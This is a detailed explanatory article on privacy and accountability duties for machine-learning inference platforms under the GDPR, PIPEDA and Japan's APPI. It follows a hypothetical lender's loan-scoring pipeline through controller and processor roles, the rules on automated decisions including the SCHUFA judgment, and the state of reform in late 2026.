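# Privacy and accountability duties for machine-learning inference platforms under GDPR, PIPEDA and Japan's APPI

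## What inference platforms do and which laws apply

An inference platform is a service that runs trained machine-learning models on its customers' data and returns predictions, scores or text. Lenders use these platforms to score loan applicants, insurers to price policies and employers to sort job applications. The deployer is the organisation that uses the output to make a decision about a person, and is usually the platform's customer. Privacy law applies to both the input data and the resulting score because both describe people.

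A platform with customers in Europe, North America and Asia soon has to comply with three privacy laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, Canada's Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) has been in force since 2001, and Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI) dates from 2003. Legislators in all three places are rewriting these laws or trying to.

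Machine-learning models go through two stages, training and inference. In training, developers supply past examples, such as old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit those examples. In inference, the numbers stay fixed and the model turns a new input into an output. Training happens occasionally, but inference happens every time somebody applies for a loan, and it takes most of the computing. *Desiderata for next generation of ML model serving* (Akoush, Paleyes and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates of up to 90% of all machine-learning compute. The legal stakes also differ, because inference leads to a decision about the applicant, while training leads to no decision about the former borrowers in the data.

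### One loan application, step by step

A hypothetical lender with customers in Germany, Ontario and Japan sends 40,000 applications a month to a platform hosted in the United States. A model there scores how likely each applicant is to repay, from 0 to 1, using three inputs: debt ratio (the share of income spent on debt), missed payments and income. The lender refuses every application that scores under 0.60. That is 30% of applications, or 12,000 a month and 144,000 a year.

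A loan application enters the platform through a software gateway, which checks the lender's credentials, gives the request an identifier and passes it on in the format that later components use. A lookup step then fetches data missing from the application form. For instance, the applicant states an income, but the missed payments come from a credit file. The platform calculates the debt ratio from the income and the debts on record.

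The platform then runs one or more models. For example, it might run a fraud detector before the repayment model. Next it applies business rules, which are ordinary if-then code. Here the rule approves applicants who score at least 0.60, a threshold the lender chose, and refuses the rest. The platform logs the inputs, model version, score and time along the way, then returns the output to the lender.

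All this can take a fraction of a second, but the platform keeps the data longer. Operators monitor a running model for drift, a gradual change in the incoming data that makes its predictions worse. To detect it, they need copies of the data that passed through the model. Akoush and colleagues also want platforms to return production data to the training tools, so that developers can update a model when its performance declines. An applicant's income may therefore end up in a gateway log, a monitoring stream and the next training set, long after the lender has sent its letter. Each copy is a separate matter for a privacy regulator, and the training copy puts the data to a new use.

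The lender's pipeline is simple. Akoush and colleagues draw a more complex one for a ride-sharing service, based on an example from Uber. It takes in several data sources, runs them through several models and pieces of business logic, and produces several outputs. Akoush and colleagues also recommend hosting many models on one server to save resources. On a platform built that way, it can be hard to trace which data produced a particular refusal.

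In the same paper, Akoush and colleagues named the GDPR, PIPEDA and the APPI as laws that govern machine learning in "sensitive decision making". They wrote that users of inference platforms must protect the privacy of the data passing through, prove that they comply with the rules, and explain the decisions their models make. They saw the platform's role as helping users do this by giving them access to the complete dataflow graph, a map of every component that data pass through between request and output. A user should be able to use the graph to find the assumptions behind an output, the inputs that contributed most to it, and the smallest change in the inputs that would alter it.

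This position paper proposes nine desirable qualities for model-serving software without running an experiment. All four authors worked at Seldon Technologies, which makes such software. The eighth quality is privacy and compliance, where the paper covers the three laws in one sentence and doesn't explain which law imposes which duty. The passage holds up well as engineering advice, but it describes the law too uniformly, because the three statutes differ greatly in how strongly they back these duties, and some of the duties fall directly on the platform as well as on its users.

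### Whom and what the three laws cover

| | GDPR | PIPEDA | APPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations covered | Those with an establishment in the EU; foreign ones that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour | Those that handle personal information in commercial activity with a real and substantial connection to Canada | Businesses that keep personal information in databases; foreign ones that handle it in connection with supplying persons in Japan |
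| Data covered | Any information relating to an identified or identifiable person | Information about an identifiable individual | Information that identifies a living individual, alone or in easy combination with other information, or that contains an official identification code |
| Regulator | National authorities (in Germany, mostly those of the states), which the European Data Protection Board coordinates | Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Personal Information Protection Commission |
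| Accountability | Article 5(2): comply, and be able to demonstrate it | Schedule 1, first principle: answer for information under the organisation's control and designate someone accountable | No general clause; separate duties |

The GDPR can apply to the platform even though it has an American address. Article 3 covers a company outside the Union when its processing relates to offering goods or services to people inside it. The lender offers loans in Germany, so it is covered wherever it has its head office. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on territorial scope apply the same test to a foreign company that, like the platform, processes data on another's behalf.

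PIPEDA has no comparable provision on foreign companies, so the Federal Court of Canada has decided how it applies to them. In *Lawson v. Accusearch* (2007), the court held that the Privacy Commissioner could investigate an American firm that sold information about Canadians. In *A.T. v. Globe24h.com* (2017), it applied the Act to a website run from Romania. The lender's Ontario customers come under PIPEDA because Ontario has no general privacy law for private companies. Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia have such laws, which largely replace PIPEDA there.

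According to PwC Legal Japan's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information*, the APPI applies to a company abroad to the extent that it handles information on individuals in Japan in connection with providing goods or services to persons in Japan. The lender clearly meets this test. The platform sells to the lender and has no dealings with the applicants, so whether it meets the test depends on how closely one connects the scoring to the loan. It would be unwise to build a service on the assumption that the APPI does not apply to the platform.

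The platform might fall outside privacy law if it never learns who the applicants are. The lender could remove the names and send only an application number with the three inputs. This is pseudonymisation, which means replacing direct identifiers with substitutes that someone can still trace back. The lender holds the key, so these remain personal data for the lender. Whether they are personal data for the platform is one of the most disputed points in European privacy law.

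In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle the question. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, pseudonymised data would no longer count as personal data for an entity without the means to re-identify the person. If this had become law, the American platform could have argued that the GDPR did not apply to its scoring of applicants. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, objected that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The member states rejected it, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

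The platform can still make a weaker form of its argument. Barczentewicz (2026), who wanted the Commission's version, finds in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, *Breyer* and *EDPS v. SRB*, already reflect the same approach. Canadian courts instead ask whether there is a serious possibility that someone could identify the individual from the information, alone or together with other available information. Under either test, a log of incomes and missed payments listed by application number is unlikely to be exempt when the platform's customer has the list matching those numbers to applicants.

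Accountability is the duty to comply and to be able to show it, and the laws differ most on this duty. Under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data must be able to demonstrate that it followed the data protection principles, so a lender that followed them but kept no evidence has still broken the rule. Accountability is also the first of the ten principles in PIPEDA's Schedule 1, but that principle covers responsibility and a designated person and does not mention proof. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia commissioners added that expectation in 2012, when their joint guidance asked organisations to be able to demonstrate a working privacy programme.

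Articles 17 to 40 of the APPI (Government of Japan, *個人情報の保護に関する法律*, 2003) set out the duties of businesses, including specifying a purpose, securing the data, supervising staff and contractors, and recording transfers to third parties. A file that satisfies a German authority will contain much, but not all, of what a Canadian or Japanese official would ask for. A&O Shearman warns in *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026) that complying with the GDPR alone will not satisfy the APPI in a number of areas.

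The regulators also differ in their power to penalise companies. European authorities can fine a company directly. *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Canada's Privacy Commissioner investigates complaints but has limited direct power to penalise anyone. Japan's commission can inspect and issue orders, but it cannot yet impose a monetary sanction itself because the part of the new legislation that grants this power is not yet in force.

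### Where reform stands in December 2026

In December 2026, the GDPR still applies as it stood before the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments to EU digital law that the Commission presented on 19 November 2025. The package was split in two, and only the part on artificial intelligence has become law.

That half amends the AI Act, a separate EU regulation of 2024 that places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers separated it from the package and sped up its passage so that new deadlines would take effect before the old one of 2 August 2026. The resulting AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review lists credit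 assessment among the stand-alone uses, so the lender has sixteen more months to comply.

The second recital of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for governance and conformity assessment. The delay covers only the AI Act's high-risk chapter, so the GDPR still applies to the lender's scoring today.

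The other half, which would amend the GDPR, is still a proposal. The member states announced their negotiating position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Negotiations between the institutions cannot begin until the European Parliament also has a position, which Rudl expects in February 2027.

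The February 2027 target for the vote has not changed since March, when Tar (2026) reported it from an internal timeline in *EU lawmakers target February 2027 for vote on digital simplification laws*. The vote may still be delayed. The campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy provisions for its *Ranking*, published on 12 October. In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, the German news site Netzpolitik's ongoing coverage of the package, still referred to the GDPR changes as planned changes.

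Both camps criticise the Council. noyb accuses the member states of agreeing to "massive loopholes", while Barczentewicz complained in June that their May draft had deleted three of the Commission's four principal GDPR reforms. The October position fits that description on the definition of personal data, which decides whether the GDPR applies at all, because the Council left the wording unchanged. According to Rudl, the Council still wants new rules on pseudonymisation, so the argument about the nameless application has shifted to those rules and may not be over.

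PIPEDA remains the law in Canada. Bill C-36, introduced by the government on 15 June 2026, would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act and transfer enforcement to a new commission. In late July, the official record, the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), listed the bill at second reading, when members debate its principle, but recorded no debate. When Rijo wrote on 19 September, two days before Parliament returned from its summer break, the bill still needed committee review, a Senate vote and royal assent.

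Two earlier bills, C-11 of 2020 and C-27 of 2022, never became law. Even if the new bill passed quickly, it would change little for the lender in the near term. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) puts the likely start at about 2030.

Japan has gone furthest. The Diet passed amendments to the APPI on 10 July 2026, and the government promulgated them on 17 July as Act No. 56 of 2026, but none of the act applies yet. In *令和8年改正個人情報保護法*, the lawyer Masayuki Watanabe (渡邉, 2026) sums up the design as giving businesses more freedom to use data, with stricter enforcement afterwards.

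The first part of the act, which brings heavier criminal penalties and new offences of improper acquisition, takes effect on 17 January 2027. The main body takes effect on a date the Cabinet must set by order, no later than 17 July 2028, according to A&O Shearman. Cabinet Orders and rules will supply much of the detail. In late August the Personal Information Protection Commission issued a draft overview of what they will cover, *資料1 個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律 政令・規則等で定める事項の全体像(案)について* (2026). For now, the lender's Japanese applicants are protected by the APPI as it stood before this act, last amended in June 2025.

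## Deciding who is responsible for the data

Four organisations take part in scoring the applicants: the lender, the platform, a developer that licenses the model to the platform, and a cloud host that rents the platform its servers. Suppose the lender also uses a language model on the platform to summarise letters in which applicants explain their missed payments. The text the lender sends to that model, including the letter, is called a prompt. All three laws assign duties according to what each organisation does with the data, but they divide those duties differently.

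### Controllers and processors under the GDPR

Under Article 4 of the GDPR, a controller decides, alone or with others, why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on these roles, only the controller may decide which data to process, about whom and for how long, and who may see them. A processor may choose the software, hardware and detailed security measures. It may also offer a ready-made service, provided the customer makes the final decision to accept the design.

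Whether a company is a controller or a processor depends on the facts, whatever its contract calls it. SWIFT, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, regarded itself as a processor. In 2006 the EU's data protection authorities concluded that it was a controller, partly because its management had decided how to give the US Treasury access to payment data.

The lender is a controller because it chose the purpose, the three inputs and the 0.60 threshold. It would still be a controller if it never saw the platform's logs, because the Court of Justice held in *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018) that a controller need not have access to the data. The platform is a processor as long as it only returns scores and summaries.

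If the developer delivers the model as a file and receives nothing back, it has no role in the scoring, though it is separately responsible for any personal data it used in training. If the platform instead forwards each request to the developer's servers, the developer becomes a sub-processor, a processor that another processor hires. The cloud host is also a sub-processor because storage counts as processing, and the Board takes that view even when the host stores only encrypted data.

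Two organisations that jointly decide the purposes and means of processing are joint controllers. The lender and the platform would be joint controllers of a list of suspected fraudsters if they built it together for both to use. Article 26 would require them to agree on who does what, but an applicant could still exercise rights against either one. Joint control can cover only some stages of an operation. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a shop with a Facebook button on its website shared responsibility for collecting visitors' data and sending them to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with them later.

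### What an Article 28 contract must contain

Article 28 of the GDPR allows the lender to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and requires a written contract. The contract must set out the subject matter, duration, nature and purpose of the processing, the types of data and the categories of people. For the scoring service, it should list debt ratio, missed payments and income, because "customer data" is too vague to establish what the platform may hold.

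The platform must agree to:

- act only on the lender's documented instructions, and warn the lender if an instruction appears unlawful
- bind its staff to confidentiality and secure the data
- help the lender answer applicants' requests and meet its duties on security, breaches and impact assessments
- delete or return the data when the service ends
- give the lender the information it needs to demonstrate compliance, and allow audits
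- follow the rules on sub-processors.

The clause on demonstrating compliance gives the lender a legal basis for requesting records of how the platform handled its data, such as the dataflow graph that Akoush and colleagues recommend.

The platform needs the lender's written authorisation to hire a sub-processor. The lender can approve each one individually or give general authorisation. If the authorisation is general, the platform must tell the lender about planned changes so that the lender can object. The platform must impose the same data protection obligations on the sub-processor and remains fully liable to the lender if the sub-processor fails to meet them. In an October 2024 opinion, the Board added that controllers should have the identity of every sub-processor in the chain readily available.

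Large platforms usually write these contracts themselves and offer them to every customer. Under the Board's guidelines, weak bargaining power is no excuse for accepting unlawful terms, so a lender that cannot get lawful ones has to find another platform.

### One accountable organisation in Canada

PIPEDA has no separate processor role. Principle 4.1.3 makes an organisation responsible for personal information in its possession or custody, including information it has transferred to a third party for processing. The organisation must use "contractual or other means" to provide a comparable level of protection. Under the Privacy Commissioner's 2009 guidelines, this protection must be generally equivalent but need not be identical. PIPEDA does not prescribe a list of contract clauses. The lender is therefore accountable to its Ontario applicants for what the platform and the cloud host do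 with their data.

Under those guidelines, a transfer for processing is a use by the lender, not a disclosure. The lender needs no new consent if the platform processes the data only for the purpose for which the lender collected it. In 2019, after investigating a breach at the credit bureau Equifax, the Commissioner abandoned this position and found that Equifax Canada had needed consent to send data to its American parent. The office returned to its 2009 position later that year, after a public consultation.

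The position changes if the recipient also uses the data for itself. To measure how well its Facebook advertising worked, Home Depot of Canada sent Meta scrambled email addresses and purchase details from customers who had asked for emailed receipts. Meta's terms also let Meta use the data for its own purposes, including targeted advertising. In 2023 the Commissioner found that Home Depot should have obtained express consent. A lender would be in much the same position if an inference platform trained its own products on the lender's prompts.

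The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026) would put more of this into statute. It lists a transfer to a service provider among the exceptions to consent, and its section 11 is headed "Same protection". In Bill C-27, its failed predecessor, the section with that heading would have required protection equivalent to what the organisation owed, and would have made a service provider subject to all the organisation's obligations if it used the data for another purpose.

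### Entrustment in Japan and the cloud exception

The APPI does not formally distinguish controllers from processors, according to Legal 500's *Japan*, and a service provider generally has the same duties as any other business. The lender must first determine whether it is supplying data to a third party, which generally requires the applicant's consent under Article 27. A company that receives data because the lender has entrusted it with handling them does not count as a third party under Article 27(5)(1), so the lender needs no consent, but Article 25 requires the lender to supervise that company.

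The Personal Information Protection Commission's reform policy of January 2026 divides supervision into choosing a suitable contractor, signing a contract and monitoring how the contractor handles the data. The contractor's security must match what the law requires of the lender.

Using a cloud service may count as entrustment, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025). There is an exception, in item 7-53 of the Q&A that the commission publishes to explain its guidelines, for a cloud provider that is not to handle the personal data on its servers. Legally, such a provider does not receive the data, so the customer does not need to obtain consent or supervise the provider. An example in Monolith Law Office's translation is a provider whose contract rules out handling the data and which applies appropriate access controls.

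The lawyer Takayuki Matsuo (松尾, *生成AIと個人情報保護法*, 2024) compares the exception to the commission's treatment of parcels. A courier carries a box of customer files without knowing what is inside, so the sender has not entrusted the courier with handling the personal data. The sender remains responsible for keeping the files safe, just as a company that uses an exempt cloud host remains responsible for keeping its data safe. The exception also met a practical need, because many cloud vendors refuse to sign their customers' supervision agreements.

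The commission applied these conditions strictly in March 2024, in a case that Watanabe and three colleagues covered in a newsletter that May. MK System's cloud software for labour and social security consultants had leaked data after a ransomware attack. The company's terms let it monitor and analyse customers' data when it judged this necessary for maintenance. It also had a maintenance account that could open the data, no technical barrier prevented it from doing so, and it had in fact handled customers' data. The commission concluded that MK System's customers had entrusted it with the data.

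The platform's cloud host might still qualify for the cloud exception. Matsuo quotes Amazon Web Services' 2024 customer agreement, under which Amazon does not access or use customers' content except to maintain or provide the service or to comply with the law. He thinks the cloud exception still applies when access is limited to such narrow purposes. Even so, the platform should check who at the host can open the data. Kimura, an official at the commission's secretariat, told a seminar in 2023 that whether a provider handles personal data depends on how the service works in practice, and urged providers and customers to settle the question together.

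### A model that reads prompts

The inference platform is much harder to fit into the exception. The language model processes an applicant's letter to summarise it, and the scoring service calculates a debt ratio. In reply to a business request for clarification, the Japanese government stated that a provider that edits or analyses stored personal data generally falls outside the exception.

In June 2023, the commission warned businesses that they might break the law if they entered personal data in a generative AI prompt without consent and the provider used the data for anything other than answering that prompt. The National Law Review's *Japanese Privacy Regulator Cautioned Businesses Regarding Issues Relating to* reports that businesses should confirm that the provider does not use the data for other purposes. The commission did not specify which provision they would break. Some lawyers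 inferred from the warning that the cloud exception applies once the provider turns training off. According to Matsuo, a 2024 textbook by Kimura takes a similar view.

The legal scholar Masahiro Sogabe rejects that inference and reads the warning as a list of the most pressing problems, not a complete set of rules. Matsuo also doubts that the exception applies. OpenAI's data processing addendum of February 2024 committed the company to "process" customer data, which is hard to reconcile with a contract term that the provider will not handle the data. Matsuo doesn't think zero data retention solves the problem either. With it, the provider does not log the prompt or the answer and holds them in memory only while it answers, but the model still analyses the letter during that time.

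If no person can ever see the prompt, only software handles the data, and it could reasonably be argued that the lender has not supplied them. Matsuo calls the legal treatment of such a service an interesting open question. The usual view, which he cites from a 2024 treatise, is that feeding data in for analysis counts as supplying them even if nobody looks. The lender should follow that view because the opposite reading relies on an ambiguous warning.

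The lender can still use the platform by treating it as an entrusted party. The lender then has to check that the platform uses the data only for the entrusted work and does not mix them with other customers' data. Alternatively, the lender could run a model on its own computers, which avoids supplying data to anyone.

### New duties for entrusted parties in Japan

The APPI currently limits what an entrusted party may do mainly by requiring the customer to supervise it. The commission found that this was not working well enough because some contractors used the data for their own purposes. Article 30-3 of the 2026 act, which is not yet in force, prohibits an entrusted party from handling personal information beyond what its task requires, with narrow exceptions for legal requirements and emergencies such as disaster relief.

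In a July 2026 newsletter, Watanabe considers it a breach to use a customer's data to train a general model or a model for other customers. He also says the entrusted task does not cover improving the contractor's own product, analysing several customers' data together or finding sales leads.

The act relaxes other duties for contractors that do not decide how to handle the data. Under Article 58-2, the contract must specify how the data will be handled, and the contractor must stay within the task and follow the contract in practice. Based on the bill, Baker McKenzie adds that the contract must require the contractor to report data breaches and breaches of the contract. Commission rules will add further terms. A contractor that qualifies keeps only its security duties and the duty to stay within its task. Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) describes the relief as available to processors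 that act solely on instructions.

Watanabe's typical cases are data entry, printing, scanning and format conversion. He thinks an AI service that uses prompts to improve its model or assess quality is unlikely to qualify, because the provider exercises its own judgement. A platform has a better case if it runs a fixed model on settings the lender has chosen, and a weaker case if it decides when to replace the model or how long to keep monitoring data. The act has no transitional rule for existing outsourcing contracts, so the lender should renegotiate any that will still be in force when the new duties start.

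### When the platform keeps the prompts

Article 28(10) of the GDPR treats a processor that decides the purposes and means of processing as a controller for that processing. For example, a platform that summarises a loan applicant's letter for a lender is a processor, but it becomes a controller for the training if it decides to train a model on the letter. It then needs its own legal ground for the training and must inform the applicant. The lender must also justify passing the letter to another controller.

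Training a model on customer data doesn't always change the platform's legal role. *AIの利用・開発に関する契約チェックリスト* (2025), a contract checklist from Japan's economy ministry (経済産業省), distinguishes training for general purposes from training only as far as the customer's own service requires. If a lender instructs the platform to adapt a model to the lender's own letters and keep that model for the lender alone, the platform can remain a processor under the GDPR and an entrusted party under the APPI. This reasoning doesn't hold if the training also benefits other customers.

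The platform's role is less clear when it monitors for abuse. It may scan prompts for attacks on the lender's account as part of the security it owes the lender. When it stores prompts so that its staff can enforce its own usage policy, it is serving its own purpose, and there is a strong argument that it is a controller for those stored prompts. A similar distinction applies to product improvement. Fixing a fault the lender reported is part of the service, but studying all customers' prompts to plan new features is not.

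Even large customers can get these contracts wrong. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor found that the European Commission broke the data protection rules for EU institutions by using Microsoft 365 under a licence that did not sufficiently specify which personal data Microsoft would collect and for what purposes. The supervisor closed the case in July 2025, after the Commission and Microsoft changed the contract and their practices.

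Model vendors' standard terms differ on these points. The table compares three services for business customers under the terms published in mid-2025.

| Service | Training on customers' data | Normal retention | Zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Only if the customer opts in | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | With OpenAI's approval, for eligible functions |
| Anthropic API | Ruled out by the commercial terms, unless the customer opts in | Up to 30 days; up to two years for content flagged as breaking the usage policy | By separate agreement |
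| Google Vertex AI | Only with the customer's permission | Cached for up to 24 hours; suspected abuse logged for up to 30 days | Customer turns off caching and obtains an exemption from abuse logging |

Vendors revise such terms often, so the lender has to check the version that governs its contract. If 4,000 applicants a month send letters, a 30-day log holds about 4,000 letters at any time. A court can also override the deletion date. In May 2025, an American court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve outputs it would otherwise have deleted. The order affected ordinary API customers until September, but not those with zero retention.

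Free services can have very different terms from paid ones. In 2025, Google could use prompts from the unpaid tier of its Gemini API to improve its products, except for users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. An employee in Toronto who tested the unpaid tier with an applicant's letter would have let Google use the letter for its own purposes.

### Who owes what

The table assigns the main duties for the lender's scoring and summaries.

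| Duty | GDPR | PIPEDA | APPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the purpose and inform applicants | Lender | Lender | Lender |
| Put a contract in place | Both, with the Article 28 terms | Lender, by contract or other means | Lender, as part of supervision |
| Control subcontracting | Lender authorises; platform stays liable to the lender | Lender remains accountable; no set procedure | Lender supervises; guidelines recommend prior notice or approval |
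| Secure the data | Both | Both | Both; the platform alone for data at a host under the cloud exception |
| Answer applicants' access and correction requests | Lender, with the platform's help | Lender | Lender |
| Warn the lender of a breach | Platform | Platform, where the contract requires it | Platform, or it reports to the commission itself |
| Keep to the entrusted task | Platform | Lender ensures this by contract | Lender ensures this by supervision; platform directly once Article 30-3 is in force |
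| Answer for the platform's own uses, such as general training | Platform as controller; lender for passing on the data | Platform; lender for the disclosure | Platform; lender for supplying a third party |

The lender can often tell from the platform's settings that its contract misdescribes the service. A contract may require deletion after 30 days while the monitoring system keeps copies for 90. A list of sub-processors may omit the model's developer although the platform sends every prompt to the developer's servers. Listing "service improvement" as a permitted purpose is a warning sign unless the contract limits it to the lender's own service. A clause that lets the platform change retention periods without asking the lender is also a warning sign, because a processor may not decide how long to keep the data.

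In Japan, a contract's reliance on the cloud exception is doubtful if the platform's support staff can open the lender's files. Zero-retention terms also need checking feature by feature, since they may not cover stored conversations or uploaded files. The lender can test this by sending a made-up loan application through the service and asking the platform to list every place where a copy remains.

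## Deciding whether a decision falls under rules on automated decisions

The lender's software refuses 12,000 applicants a month because they score under 0.60. Under the GDPR, a company may leave such a decision to software only in limited circumstances. PIPEDA and the APPI have no separate rule on automated decisions, so in Ontario and Japan the lender follows the general rules for using personal information.

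### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ..." if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a prohibition in principle, so it also protects people who never object.

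A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's legal status or rights. Barry Sookman (2022) quotes the British regulator's example of a profile that determines whether someone gets housing benefit. Refusing a loan usually has no legal effect, because nobody is entitled to borrow from a particular lender, but it can affect the applicant just as seriously. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The lender's 28,000 monthly approvals also count, because each leads to a contract, but few applicants would challenge them.

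Article 22(2) allows the lender to automate the decision in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the applicant's interests
- the applicant has explicitly consented.

If the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must also let applicants obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

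European regulators interpreted "necessary" narrowly in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions. Automation isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. The guidelines accept that volume can make it necessary, for example when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one post. The lender could make the same argument about its 40,000 applications a month, but a regulator might reply that the lender could hire more loan officers. Consent must be freely given, and an applicant who can only accept the software's decision or go elsewhere has little choice. To rely on consent, the lender would have to offer a decision by a person as an alternative.

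Article 22(4) adds a limit for sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or religion. An automated decision may use them only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and with suitable safeguards in either case. A contract with the person is not enough to allow their use. Debt ratio, missed payments and income are not sensitive in themselves, but the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal sensitive information also count. The lender would face this limit if it started scoring applicants on bank transactions that include payments to a clinic or a church.

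Consumer loans also come under a separate EU law with a lower threshold. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives applicants a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing, so they can have that right even if a loan officer made the final decision.

### When the score itself is the decision

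The Court of Justice (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that scores people on how likely they are to pay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender had refused OQ, a consumer, a loan because of a SCHUFA score, and OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and to erase data (Thomas Helbing, *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*).

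SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

The CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The calculation was plainly profiling. Its effect was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court's findings, lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

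The judges were also concerned that applicants would be less protected if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to give them the information that the GDPR requires about automated decisions. The lender would have to, but usually could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) notes that the CJEU followed its Advocate General, who proposes a solution before the judges rule.

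The judgment permits credit scoring only under certain conditions, according to the court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). The law firm Michalsons reports that the case went back to the Wiesbaden court, which was to decide whether a German exemption allows credit scoring based solely on an automated decision. The Wiesbaden judges had already expressed serious doubts that the exemption was compatible with EU law, so the lender would be unwise to rely on it.

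The CJEU also did not set a percentage for "draws strongly". A lender that refuses almost everyone with a low score clearly meets the test. A lender that treats the score as a minor factor and regularly lends to low scorers probably does not. A wide range of lending practices falls between these two.

### Selling scores and hosting models

A platform is in SCHUFA's position if it calculates scores from data it gathered for its own business and sells those scores to lenders. It is the controller of that scoring, and a low score can count as an automated decision by the platform. The platform then needs one of the three exceptions, which is difficult for a company that has no contact with applicants and so cannot easily ask for their consent.

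Whether the score counts as a decision depends on what the lender does with it, which the platform's logs do not record. A platform that sells scores should therefore ask its customers how many applicants below each score still got a loan. It also needs an agreement on who will inform applicants and who will respond if they contest a score.

The hypothetical lender's platform only hosts a model and is a processor, so the lender is responsible for both the score and the refusal. The platform does not need its own exception. This follows from the GDPR's general rules on roles, not from the SCHUFA judgment, because SCHUFA was a controller.

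Many services fall between these two. A platform that offers its own ready-made credit model and recommends a threshold can remain a processor if the lender makes the final choice and the model uses only the lender's data. The case for calling it a processor is much weaker if the platform adds data from other customers to applications or decides for itself who passes.

### What counts as real human involvement

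Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company might try to avoid it by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal, a risk that "has long been a concern", according to the barristers' chambers Cloisters in *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. Under the 2018 guidelines, token involvement does not count. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

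Hamburg's data protection commissioner warned that the SCHUFA judgment also affects AI systems that prepare decisions for people, as DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports. The commissioner said whoever makes the final decision needs enough expertise and time to question the machine's result.

In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority consulted on guidance on human review of automated decisions, covering the reviewer, the design of the technology, the work process and the organisation's governance. Even a competent reviewer may have no real influence if the screen shows only a score, or if managers discourage staff from departing from it. In a September 2025 briefing, the European Data Protection Supervisor questioned the assumption that adding a person to an automated process is enough to prevent harm.

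Time is the easiest of these conditions to check. Suppose the lender gives its 12,000 monthly refusals to four officers who each work 20 eight-hour days. Each officer has to handle 150 files a day, which leaves 3.2 minutes per file with no breaks. Spending 15 minutes on each file would take 3,000 hours a month and require about 19 officers. A regulator would have good reason to doubt that the four officers study the applications.

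If officers check 5% of refusals before the letters go out, the other 11,400 applicants still receive a decision from software alone. Offering a review after the refusal also leaves the first decision automated. That review is a safeguard the lender owes when it makes automated decisions.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The Digital Omnibus proposal would change the first two paragraphs of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording and marks the member states' changes to it. Under the Commission's version, a company could make a solely automated decision with serious effects "only where" it met one of the same three conditions as today. The contract condition would apply even if a person could have made the decision.

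Under this version, the lender would no longer have to explain why it did not hire more loan officers. The accompanying recital would still require the lender to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. The Commission gives legal certainty as its reason for the change.

In *Beyond Simplification*, the civil rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi) objects to both changes. It argues that the first would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. It expects the second to make automation the default in areas such as employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality. The first objection is weaker, because the new text would still prohibit any decision that met none of the conditions. The second identifies a real loss for applicants, because the change would remove their main legal argument that the lender should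 have had a person decide.

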